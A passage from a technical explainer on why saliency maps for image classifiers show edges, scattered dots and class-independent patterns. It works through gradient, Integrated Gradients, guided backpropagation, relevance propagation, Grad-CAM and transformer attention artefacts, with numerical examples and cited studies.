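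The map differs from the output of an edge filter. A step from 1 to 300 gives the same gradient as a step from 1 to 3, because the same units are on, whereas the Sobel filter's response grows with the step. A step from 1 to 1.2 doesn't appear in the map because it leaves every unit off. With this filter, the map also omits falling steps, such as 3 to 1, however large they are. A filter with only positive weights would turn every unit on and make the gradient the same everywhere, but when nine weights have random signs, all nine have the same sign in only one filter out of 256.

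For deeper networks, Adebayo and colleagues write only that "perhaps a similar principle applies". Part of the argument carries over if every layer moves its filters one pixel at a time and the network ends by averaging over all positions. Well inside a flat area, each filter's units are then all on or all off, so the gradient is constant there and can vary only near an edge. But a unit in a late layer of an ImageNet classifier depends on a large part of the picture, so very few pixels are far enough from every edge for this to constrain the map much.

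The averaging at the end also matters. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a random network with one convolutional layer and a final layer that has a separate random weight for every filter at every position. They proved that the network's ordinary gradient is close to random noise if there are enough filters. The gradient still contains a term that depends on the image, but it is small compared with the noise. The two results are compatible because separate weights make the gradient noisy even in flat areas, while sum-pooling gives every position the same weight. VGG-16 has separate weights for each position after the last convolutional layer, whereas ResNet-50 averages over positions, so this kind of edge artefact may well be stronger in ResNet-50.

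Kapishnikov and colleagues saw something similar in a trained classifier. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the gradient marked the edges of both animals whichever class they chose. The architecture may explain this, but they also suggest another cause. The class probabilities must add up to one, so removing the dog raises the probability of "cat", which gives the dog's pixels a gradient. Computing the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids this effect, but not any effect of the architecture.

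### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply a gradient by a number taken from the image. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits Integrated Gradients into two parts: the distance between the image and the reference input, and the gradients accumulated along the path between them. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) points out that the distance does not depend on the model's parameters. If the accumulated gradients are noisy, the distance may be the only structure left in the map.

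Suppose the gradients are random numbers with a typical size of 1. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 then gets an average score of about 0.9 in absolute value, and one with a brightness of 0.1 gets about 0.1. Individual scores vary, so the map is a grainy copy of the photograph, but it still shows the boundary between the bright and dark areas.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this without using a network. For each ImageNet picture x, they drew two random vectors, u and v, and compared the products x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v. The image dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this type "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look noisy, as they tend to. Multiplying by the image is therefore enough to produce a recognisable picture, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of a trained network's map comes from that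 multiplication, because a trained network's gradients are not random.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, measured the effect on MNIST, a set of small images of white handwritten digits on black. They multiplied images by random vectors and computed the rank correlation between the absolute values of two such products. Even without the black pixels, the correlation was 0.424. Including them raises the correlation much further, because nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black reference input all those pixels score zero for every network. Two random positive vectors with zeros in the same half of their entries already have a rank correlation above 0.8.

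Keeping the signs removes most of the resemblance. A random gradient is as often negative as positive, so multiplying it by the image preserves the image's brightness but gives it random signs. Sundararajan and Taly found that the signed correlation between maps from a trained network and a randomised one fell to zero. They blame the apparent similarity more on displaying absolute values than on the method itself. This is a fair defence of the attribution values, but many published maps show absolute values, and their viewers see mainly the image.

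For a linear model S(x) = w·x + b, Integrated Gradients has a simple form. The gradient is w everywhere on the path, so the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ

Adebayo and colleagues print this result with an extra factor of one half that doesn't follow from the definition. With weights 2 and −1, an image (3, 1), a reference of zero and b = 0, the output is 5. The scores are 6 and −1, which add up to 5 as they should, while the halved scores add up to only 2.5. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion that random weights produce a noisy version of the image, because a constant factor doesn't change how the map looks.

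The two methods are also identical in some non-linear networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a proof that Integrated Gradients with a zero reference equals gradient times input whenever scaling the image by a non-negative number scales the output by the same number. A ReLU network without constant terms has this property. In the six-pixel example above, both methods give 0, −2, −1, 4.5, 1.5 and 0, which add up to the output of 3. Multiplying by the input has tripled the scores on the bright side of the step. Real classifiers have constant terms, so the two methods are at best approximately equal for them.

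The plain gradient, SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM avoid this effect because they do not multiply by the input. The effect does occur in DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network, and in the basic rule of relevance propagation.

### Dark objects and the reference input

One argument for the multiplication is that, in a linear model, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, so a pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that black is a natural way to represent absent features, because an object classifier's prediction for a black image is close to neutral.

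The disagreement is about whether black pixels count as "absent". In an MNIST image of a 3, the black gaps on the left distinguish it from an 8, but a method that uses black as its reference gives those gaps a score of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this fault as confusing "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

Photographs show the same fault. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients with a black reference left the centre of a black beetle dark and highlighted the bright background. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts get no score. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black reference for photographs of skin cancer because melanomas are often dark and would get almost no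 importance.

A different reference changes which pixels lose out:

- **A blurred copy of the image** favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, as Sturmfels and colleagues note. With the simplest blur, the average of a pixel and its four direct neighbours, the difference between image and reference is exactly −1/5 of the Laplace filter's output. For the columns of 10 and 90 used earlier to illustrate edge filters, the difference is −16 and 16 on either side of the step and zero elsewhere. The method then multiplies the gradients by an edge map.
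- **Black and white together**, the pair that XRAI uses, balance the factor in front of the integral, because a pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). The signed scores can still cancel, however. In a linear model they add up to (2xᵢ − 1)wᵢ, which is zero for a medium grey pixel.
- **Random noise** avoids a fixed blind colour, but some pixels of the reference will happen to match the image, so a single random reference leaves random gaps. Averaging over many fills them in.
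- **Other pictures from the dataset**, averaged in the same way, also avoid singling out one colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduces this method as expected gradients.

The accumulated gradients can also be a problem. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the network's output for the correct class rose early on the path from black to the full image and then flattened, so most of the score came from very dark versions of the photograph. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the early part of such a path can lie outside the range of the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. If so, much of the score may depend on behaviour the network did not learn from real pictures.

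Methods that hide parts of the image have a similar problem. A grey square over a grey wall changes almost nothing, so occlusion gives the wall a low score even if the classifier depends on it. RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero, which has no effect on pixels that are already black.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a network with random weights, this makes the map an approximate copy of the image.

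Consider one small patch of the image, y, and the filters applied to it. The ordinary gradient for the patch adds up every filter that is on, each multiplied by its weight vᵢ in the final layer:

gradient for the patch = Σᵢ vᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, over the filters with w⁽ⁱ⁾·y > 0

Guided backpropagation does the same but drops every filter with a negative vᵢ. For example, suppose patches have two pixels and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and their opposites. For a patch (1, 1), the active filters, those with a positive product, are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and they add up to (2, 2). For a patch (1, 0), the active filters are (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and they add up to (3, 0). Each sum has the shape of its patch because the active filters all point roughly the same way as the patch, and the parts of them that point elsewhere cancel.

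This works only if no filters are subtracted. With final weights of 1, −1 and 1, the ordinary gradient for the patch (1, 1) is (1, 0) − (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 0), so the patch is lost. Random weights are negative half the time, so the ordinary gradient gives noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, so every remaining filter contributes in the direction of the patch. Putting the patches back together gives the image, whichever class is being explained.

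The proof assumes that all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, that there are many filters, and that all patches have the same norm (the square root of the sum of their squared pixel values). The last assumption affects how the map looks. Before making it, Nie and colleagues arrive at a score of

score of pixel i ∝ xᵢ × Σ 1/‖y‖, over the patches y that contain pixel i

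For the signal 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and patches three pixels wide, the formula gives 1.73, 1.46, 1.11, 2.17, 1.84 and 1.73. The dark and the bright stretch get the same score, and only the step stands out. When the patches differ in brightness, the recovered "image" is therefore closer to an edge map. (This holds for positive pixel values. Many classifiers first subtract an average colour, which would make the darker stretch negative.)

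Small filters matter because it takes few random filters to cover all directions in a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, it takes at most on the order of a thousand filters to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a random network with each hidden unit connected to the whole image produced noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the second type of network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

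DeconvNet, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, blocks negative signals as it passes them back through the network, but does not check whether a unit was on for the image. In the simple random network it produces noise, because without that check the filters have no connection to the patch. Max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small window, restores the connection. The strongest unit is nearly always one that was on, so passing the signal back only to that unit has almost the same effect as the missing check. The slight difference may explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

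The proof assumes random weights, so it does not apply to trained networks. For VGG-16, Nie and colleagues give a looser argument based on measurements of the trained network. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, and that layer removes most patches without edges. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. The weights leading into any two units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, so the backward signals from different units produce nearly the same picture. The result is a partial copy of the image that favours edges and hardly depends on the class.

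Two of their experiments support the last point. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they compared maps for two randomly chosen classes, and the maps differed much less with guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than with the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

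The guided backpropagation map does depend partly on what the network has learned. Nie and colleagues compared it with an edge filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour. The pictures looked very similar, but guided backpropagation also left out some of the background, because the trained convolutional weights determine which patches the layers let through. The map still carries little information about why the network preferred one class to another. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from this map, so only its coarse outline depends on the class.

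In the sum-pooling network at the start of this section, every signal that reaches a ReLU from above is 1, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to block and gives the same result as the plain gradient. Its extra rule therefore does not cause the edges in that network's saliency maps.

### Relevance rules that converge to a single map

Some variants of relevance propagation also pass back only positive values. One of them, the z⁺-rule, ignores negative contributions, so a unit with relevance 3 and input contributions of 4 and −1 passes 3 back to the first input and 0 to the second. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed that applying this rule over many layers makes the result nearly independent of where the relevance started.

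Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Suppose every layer has two units, left and right. The left unit passes 80% of its relevance to the left unit below and 20% to the right one, while the right unit passes 30% to the left and 70% to the right. The relevance starts entirely on the left when explaining one class and entirely on the right when explaining another. The table shows how much ends up on the left.

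| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relevance starts on the left | 100% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 60.04% |
| All relevance starts on the right | 0% | 30% | 45% | 52.5% | 59.94% |

The difference halves with every layer, and after ten layers the two classes have almost the same map. In general, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The layers near the output can then change only the overall scale or sign of the map, and normalising the map for display removes the scale. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6) keeps the two vectors at right angles, however often it is applied.

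The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem shows only a tendency. To measure how strong this tendency is, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors back through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. They then computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction. Nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the z⁺-rule's median was above 0.999999.

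They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a picture containing both a cat and a spaniel, the z⁺-rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues note that this problem is easy to miss on the usual test sets because most of their pictures show one object.

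Convergence explains why the maps ignore the class but not, by itself, why they show edges. The shared direction depends on the image and the earlier layers, which contain many edge filters. Sixt and colleagues observe that the maps highlight low-level features and contours. They add that this may do little harm where local features are enough for the diagnosis, as may be the case for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

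The relevance methods Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use the z⁺-rule, so they converge too. A variant that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 also converged. Much larger weights prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. Guided backpropagation also lost the information from later layers, but the theorem does not cover it because blocking negative signals is not a matrix multiplication.

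The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion all avoid this convergence, as does the basic rule of relevance propagation, which keeps negative values. Of the modified rules, Sixt and colleagues count only DeepLIFT as avoiding it. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

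A common repair uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and a converging rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the map then responds to changes in the later layers, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer. The converging rule still determines the fine detail within each area, including its edges.

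## Why do saliency maps break up into scattered dots and small clusters?

Gradient maps often look grainy, with high and low scores alternating over short distances even inside a smooth area such as a dog's flank. Much of this grain comes from the layers that shrink the network's internal grids as it classifies the picture. The backward pass enlarges these grids again, and in most convolutional networks this gives some pixels far more of the gradient than their neighbours.

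### How shrinking layers single out pixels

A max-pooling layer outputs only the largest value in each small window, usually 2 × 2, so that value receives the window's entire gradient. Average pooling outputs the mean of the four values, so each receives a quarter of the gradient. The table shows both gradients for a 4 × 4 grid, where the output is the sum of the four pooled values.

| Row | Values | Gradient with max-pooling | Gradient with average pooling |
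|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 4 | 1, 2, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers, which together reduce a 224 × 224 grid to 7 × 7. If the network had only these layers, the gradient would reach 49 of the 50,176 pixels. The convolutional layers in between spread each signal over neighbouring pixels, which turns single dots into small clusters.

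The zero gradients are correct, because slightly raising a value that is below the window's maximum doesn't change the output. But they are a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. If a window holds 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the 5 gets the whole gradient, yet setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.1 because 4.9 becomes the maximum.

Strided convolutions, which move their filter more than one pixel at a time, cause a different kind of unevenness. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so its windows don't overlap and each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output therefore repeats the filter's four weights across the image, even though the image is uniform. If the filter moved one pixel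 at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

Larger filters overlap unevenly. A 3 × 3 filter of ones with a stride of two covers some pixels once, others twice and others four times, so the gradient alternates between 1 and 2 along one row and between 2 and 4 along the next.

This unevenness also affects the forward pass, so the network may really depend more on some pixels than on their neighbours. Herdt and colleagues replaced most of the strided convolutions in several trained networks with a smoother form of downsampling, which they trained to imitate the original layers. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, going from 76.15% to 76.05%. Gradient maps computed at its hidden layers became smoother. Their total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring scores,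 fell by 8.2%.

However, the smoother networks did worse when the researchers deleted the parts of the image that DeepLIFT scored highest, with deletion scores 11.8% worse on average across the ImageNet networks. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may rely on fewer pixels because of their strided layers. If so, part of the checkerboard reflects which pixels the network relies on, even though it comes from the architecture and not from training.

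### Measuring fine detail with the Fourier slope

The Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the image once to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) average the strength of the waves at each frequency over all directions and fit a straight line to the result. The slope of this line, called the Fourier slope, is steeply negative for smooth maps and close to zero for maps with a lot of fine detail.

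The table shows the calculation for a row of eight pixels, each scoring 0 or 1.

| Waves across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring pixels at 1 | 4 | 2.61 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 | −0.95 |
| One isolated pixel at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An isolated dot contains every frequency in equal strength, and a thin outline also contains many high frequencies. The slope of a map's frequency spectrum therefore separates smooth maps from detailed ones, but not outlines from dots.

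Muzellec and colleagues found that, averaged over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more fine detail than maps from methods that hide parts of the image, such as occlusion and RISE, with Grad-CAM in between. Some of this difference reflects the coarser resolution of methods that hide whole blocks. The main results are for ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, but a newer convolutional network and a vision transformer gave similar results.

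Following the gradient backwards through the network gives better evidence about the cause. In ResNet50V2, fine detail increased sharply at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed fairly stable within each block. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the jumps don't depend on training. Average pooling reduced the fine detail considerably but did not eliminate it.

For ResNet50, the average-pooling version also removed the strided convolutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate max-pooling. VGG-16 is a cleaner test because it has no strided convolutions. In VGG-16, too, fine detail rose sharply at the max-pooling layers, with or without training, and average pooling reduced it. Moving the max-pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also reduced it, but a stride of four produced no more fine detail than a stride of two.

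### Does filtering out the detail make maps more faithful?

Muzellec and colleagues argue that the fine detail is mostly noise. They tested how well the gradient predicts the network's output after a small change ε to the image:

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Removing the high frequencies from the gradient increased the prediction error only slightly, and much less than replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise. This result depends on which image changes, ε, were tested. If ε brightens every pixel equally, for example, fine positive and negative detail in the gradient cancels out, so removing it can't affect the prediction. Testing whether the network responds to fine detail requires changes that contain fine detail.

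Their method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each combination of network and saliency method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images. To calculate this score, they average the class probability while adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance, then subtract the average while removing pixels from the full image in the same order. They then tested FORGrad on another 1,280 images. The table gives the results for ResNet50, including μFidelity, which measures whether the scores of random groups of pixels match the effect of removing those groups.

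| Method | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, filtered | μFidelity, original | μFidelity, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

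VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, did not improve. Without any filter, RISE scored 0.41 for faithfulness and Grad-CAM scored 0.31.

The improvement is less surprising because FORGrad chooses its cut-off to optimise the same score that measures the improvement. Testing on different images rules out a cut-off that merely suits the first set, but the score could still favour smooth maps regardless of what the network uses.

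Muzellec and colleagues checked for such a bias with random maps. They placed a smooth blob at a random position, then scattered the blob's pixels over the whole image. The blobs had a faithfulness of −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, so smoothness alone did not raise the score. On μFidelity, the scattered pixels scored 0.31 and the blobs 0.14, compared with 0.39 for the real gradient map. μFidelity clearly favours fine detail, so FORGrad's failure to improve it is weak evidence against the method.

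But random blobs often miss the object, so this check can't show whether a smooth map in the right place has an advantage over a scattered one. The two parts of the faithfulness score suggest that it may. When random noise replaced the missing pixels, filtering the plain gradient raised the score for restoring pixels from 0.27 to 0.37, but made the score for removing them slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Of the seven gradient-based methods, five did worse on removal after filtering, one was unchanged and only Integrated Gradients improved.

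So the filtered maps are better for selecting areas from which the network can recognise the class, but generally no better for finding pixels whose removal worsens its performance. One likely reason is that a smooth map restores connected regions, which look more like a normal photograph than isolated dots do. The experiment supports filtering for some purposes, but does not prove that the dots were false.

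### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLU units

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) instead attribute the noise to background features. A ReLU unit passes on any positive signal, whether or not it helps to identify the class, so these features can reach the upper layers and the gradient can travel back down to them. Small gradients in irrelevant areas may then grow as the backward pass multiplies them layer by layer.

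Kim and colleagues tested whether gradient maps highlight useless pixels by covering the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 square of random noise. The square gave no information about the class, and the network's accuracy was almost unchanged (73.1%, compared with 74.6% on normal images). Yet the gradient maps had non-zero scores inside the square.

They conclude that the maps can be untruthful, but the experiment shows only that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task. Those pixels may still affect the model. The square never changed during training, so nothing in training would have made the network insensitive to changes in it. Altering the noise afterwards might well have changed the logits, in which case the gradient correctly reflected the network's sensitivity.

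In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues hid activations inside the network, using 100 images with outlined objects. Hiding activations that belonged to the object reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than hiding those of the background did. Background features nevertheless seemed to pass through the network about as readily as object features, though the team judged this by eye and left measuring it for later work.

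RectGrad, the proposed remedy, lets the gradient pass back through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. Suppose four units with activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 have gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a threshold of 10 lets the gradient through only the second unit. The fourth unit is blocked despite having the largest gradient, because its activation is 0.

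RectGrad produces much cleaner maps, but the user decides how sparse they are. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, removing the lowest 80% to 90% of products in each layer left the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass. Removing more than 95% left mainly the spots on its wings. Small clusters in such a map are therefore not enough to show that the network used only a few spots.

Kim and colleagues also suggest changing how the gradient passes through max-pooling, by sharing it among the values in each window in proportion to their size instead of giving it all to the largest. In the top left window of the grid above, which holds 1, 3, 4 and 2, the shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Sharing the gradient makes RectGrad's maps smoother, though the result is no longer the true gradient. The two explanations for noisy maps are compatible, because irrelevant features can bring the gradient into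 the background and pooling can then break it up into dots.

### Different dots from equally good networks

Two networks trained from different random starting weights can reach similar accuracy but produce different gradient maps. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For one picture of a golf ball, the areas that individual networks highlighted barely overlapped, but the researchers picked such examples by hand.

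The paper measured the variation with a signal-to-noise ratio, the overall size of the average map divided by the overall size of the standard deviation between networks. A value below 1 means the differences between networks are larger than what they have in common.

| Method on ResNet-18, Imagenette | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to Integrated Gradients) | 0.68 |
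| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 |

Networks with identical starting weights still produced different maps because training also presents the images in random order. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, adding ReLU units, max-pooling or extra layers lowered the ratio sharply, while adding more filters per layer raised it.

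Averaging the maps of several networks removes much of the variation. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 50 networks improves it about sevenfold. Woerl and colleagues show averages over 50 networks in which the highlighted areas are much more coherent than in the maps of single networks.

The average helps show which parts of a picture generally indicate a golf ball, but it doesn't describe any one of the 50 networks. A developer checking a particular classifier needs that classifier's own map. Disagreement between maps doesn't prove any of them wrong, since the networks may have learned to use different pixels.

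### Patch grids in vision transformers

FORGrad helped less on a vision transformer, where the faithfulness of the plain gradient rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. This kind of network has no max-pooling. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and uses the same linear layer to turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then combine information across tokens, and many models add a class token that collects information for the classifier.

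The layer that creates the tokens is in effect a strided convolution with windows that don't overlap. Suppose that each patch is two pixels wide and the layer's weights are 3 and −1. If the gradients at three neighbouring tokens are 1, 1 and 2, the pixel gradients are 3, −1, 3, −1, 6 and −2. The same pattern repeats in every patch, and its strength doubles at the border between the second and third patches. Real tokens hold hundreds of numbers, so the repetition is less exact, but the grid can still be visible.

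Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove these grids in three steps. They start by treating each layer as a matrix L(X) that depends on the layer's input X, plus a constant:

F(X) = L(X)X + B

The derivative then has two parts. One is L(X) itself, and the other comes from how L(X) changes with the input. DAVE drops the second part because it can be very unstable. For example, the function f(x) = x(1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)) multiplies x by a factor between 0.99 and 1.01. But near x = 1, its derivative swings between about −9 and 11, almost entirely because of tiny changes in that factor.

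Next, DAVE rotates copies of the image by small random angles, computes a map for each copy, rotates the maps back and averages them. The object lines up again, but the patch grid was fixed to the frame, so it now lies at a different angle in each map and fades in the average. DAVE also adds a little random noise to each copy, as SmoothGrad does, and then multiplies the averaged map by the image.

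On DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labelled images, DAVE scored 65.8% on the grid pointing game, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method and 30.0% for gradient times input. Its lead on the original ViT-B was under two percentage points. The target class's probability also fell least with DAVE when the researchers removed the lowest-scored pixels first.

Removing the grid depends on a judgement about what an explanation should include. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid-like components affect the model's behaviour, but consider them uninformative because they hardly change from image to image. DAVE therefore leaves out some of what the output is sensitive to. Like gradient times input, it also gives a score of zero to pixels with a value of zero.

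### Bright spots in the background

Transformer attention maps, which show how strongly the class token draws on each patch, can also contain isolated bright spots far from the object. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots in DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, to about 2% of its tokens. These tokens had roughly ten times the norm of the others and mostly came from uniform background.

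High-norm tokens hold little information about their own patch. A simple linear model could identify a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole picture. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier that used one high-norm token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one that used an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

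They then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, the attention maps became smoother, and DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that the location of the spots means little. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, fewer than ten units in one layer appeared to drive the high-norm tokens. The researchers could move the spots anywhere in the picture, even into the shape of a heart, by editing a small set of these units. Moving the spots to an empty token outside the picture left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%, while switching the units off reduced it by about 20%. The network's accuracy therefore depends on the computation, but a bright spot in the sky doesn't mean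 that the sky contained evidence for the classification.

High-norm tokens do not explain every bright spot. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found strong spots in the attention maps of one DINOv2 model where the tokens had normal norms. They also found high-norm tokens in several small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked such tokens to large models. In Swin, a transformer that works on local windows, high-norm tokens were better than ordinary ones for reconstructing the pixels of their patch, so they had not lost their local information.

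It is still unclear why the tokens arise. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) mentions one proposed cause, the softmax function inside the attention layers. Softmax forces each token's attention weights to add up to one, so the layer must assign all of that weight even when some of it isn't needed for any patch.

### Grad-CAM and broad blobs

Grad-CAM has the opposite fault, which is that its maps are too coarse to show small details. In a standard ResNet-50, the map has only 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell represents a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Even if the network relied on a single pixel, the map would show a blob covering at least 2% of the image.

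Maps with broad blobs can do well on tests that use boxes. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM and its relatives had the highest box scores on convolutional networks and most transformers, but tests with exact object outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy.

Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but in the ResNet-18 experiment it also cut the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.36 to 1.17. So some of Grad-CAM's stability comes from leaving out details that differ between the networks.

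## Do the maps change when the model or its training labels are randomised?

If a pattern in a saliency map comes from what the network learned, it should disappear when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways: by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, and by training a new network on shuffled labels. An edge filter gives the same output in both tests because it uses only the image.

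### Maps that look like an edge filter's output

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the output of an edge filter for three photographs. Several maps looked strikingly like the filter's output, and those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar on a numerical measure. The researchers also multiplied a photograph by its edge-filter output, which sets everything except the edges to zero, and computed maps for the result. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the full photograph.

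A saliency map's resemblance to an edge filter's output is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show where the edges come from. If the trained network really relies on edges, a correct map will also look like the filter's output. Adebayo and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias. An edge filter often marks parts of the picture that seem relevant to the class, so a viewer may accept them as an explanation.

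### How the two tests work

In the weight test, the researchers first replace the weights of the layer that produces the logits with random numbers, recompute the map and compare it with the original. They then do the same for the next layer down, and so on until the whole network is random, which takes 17 steps for Inception v3. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in all the others.

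Adebayo and colleagues test the effect of labels by shuffling those of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7. They train a network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it can do only by memorising individual images. The network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if randomising the diagnoses in the training data did not change an explanation of a CT scan, the explanation did not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

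They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways:

- **Signed rank correlation** compares the order of the scores, from the most negative to the most positive.
- **Absolute rank correlation** does the same after removing the minus signs.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares the averages, variances and covariance of the two maps in small windows.
- **HOG similarity** records the directions of the edges in each block of the map and correlates the results, so it is especially relevant to outlines.

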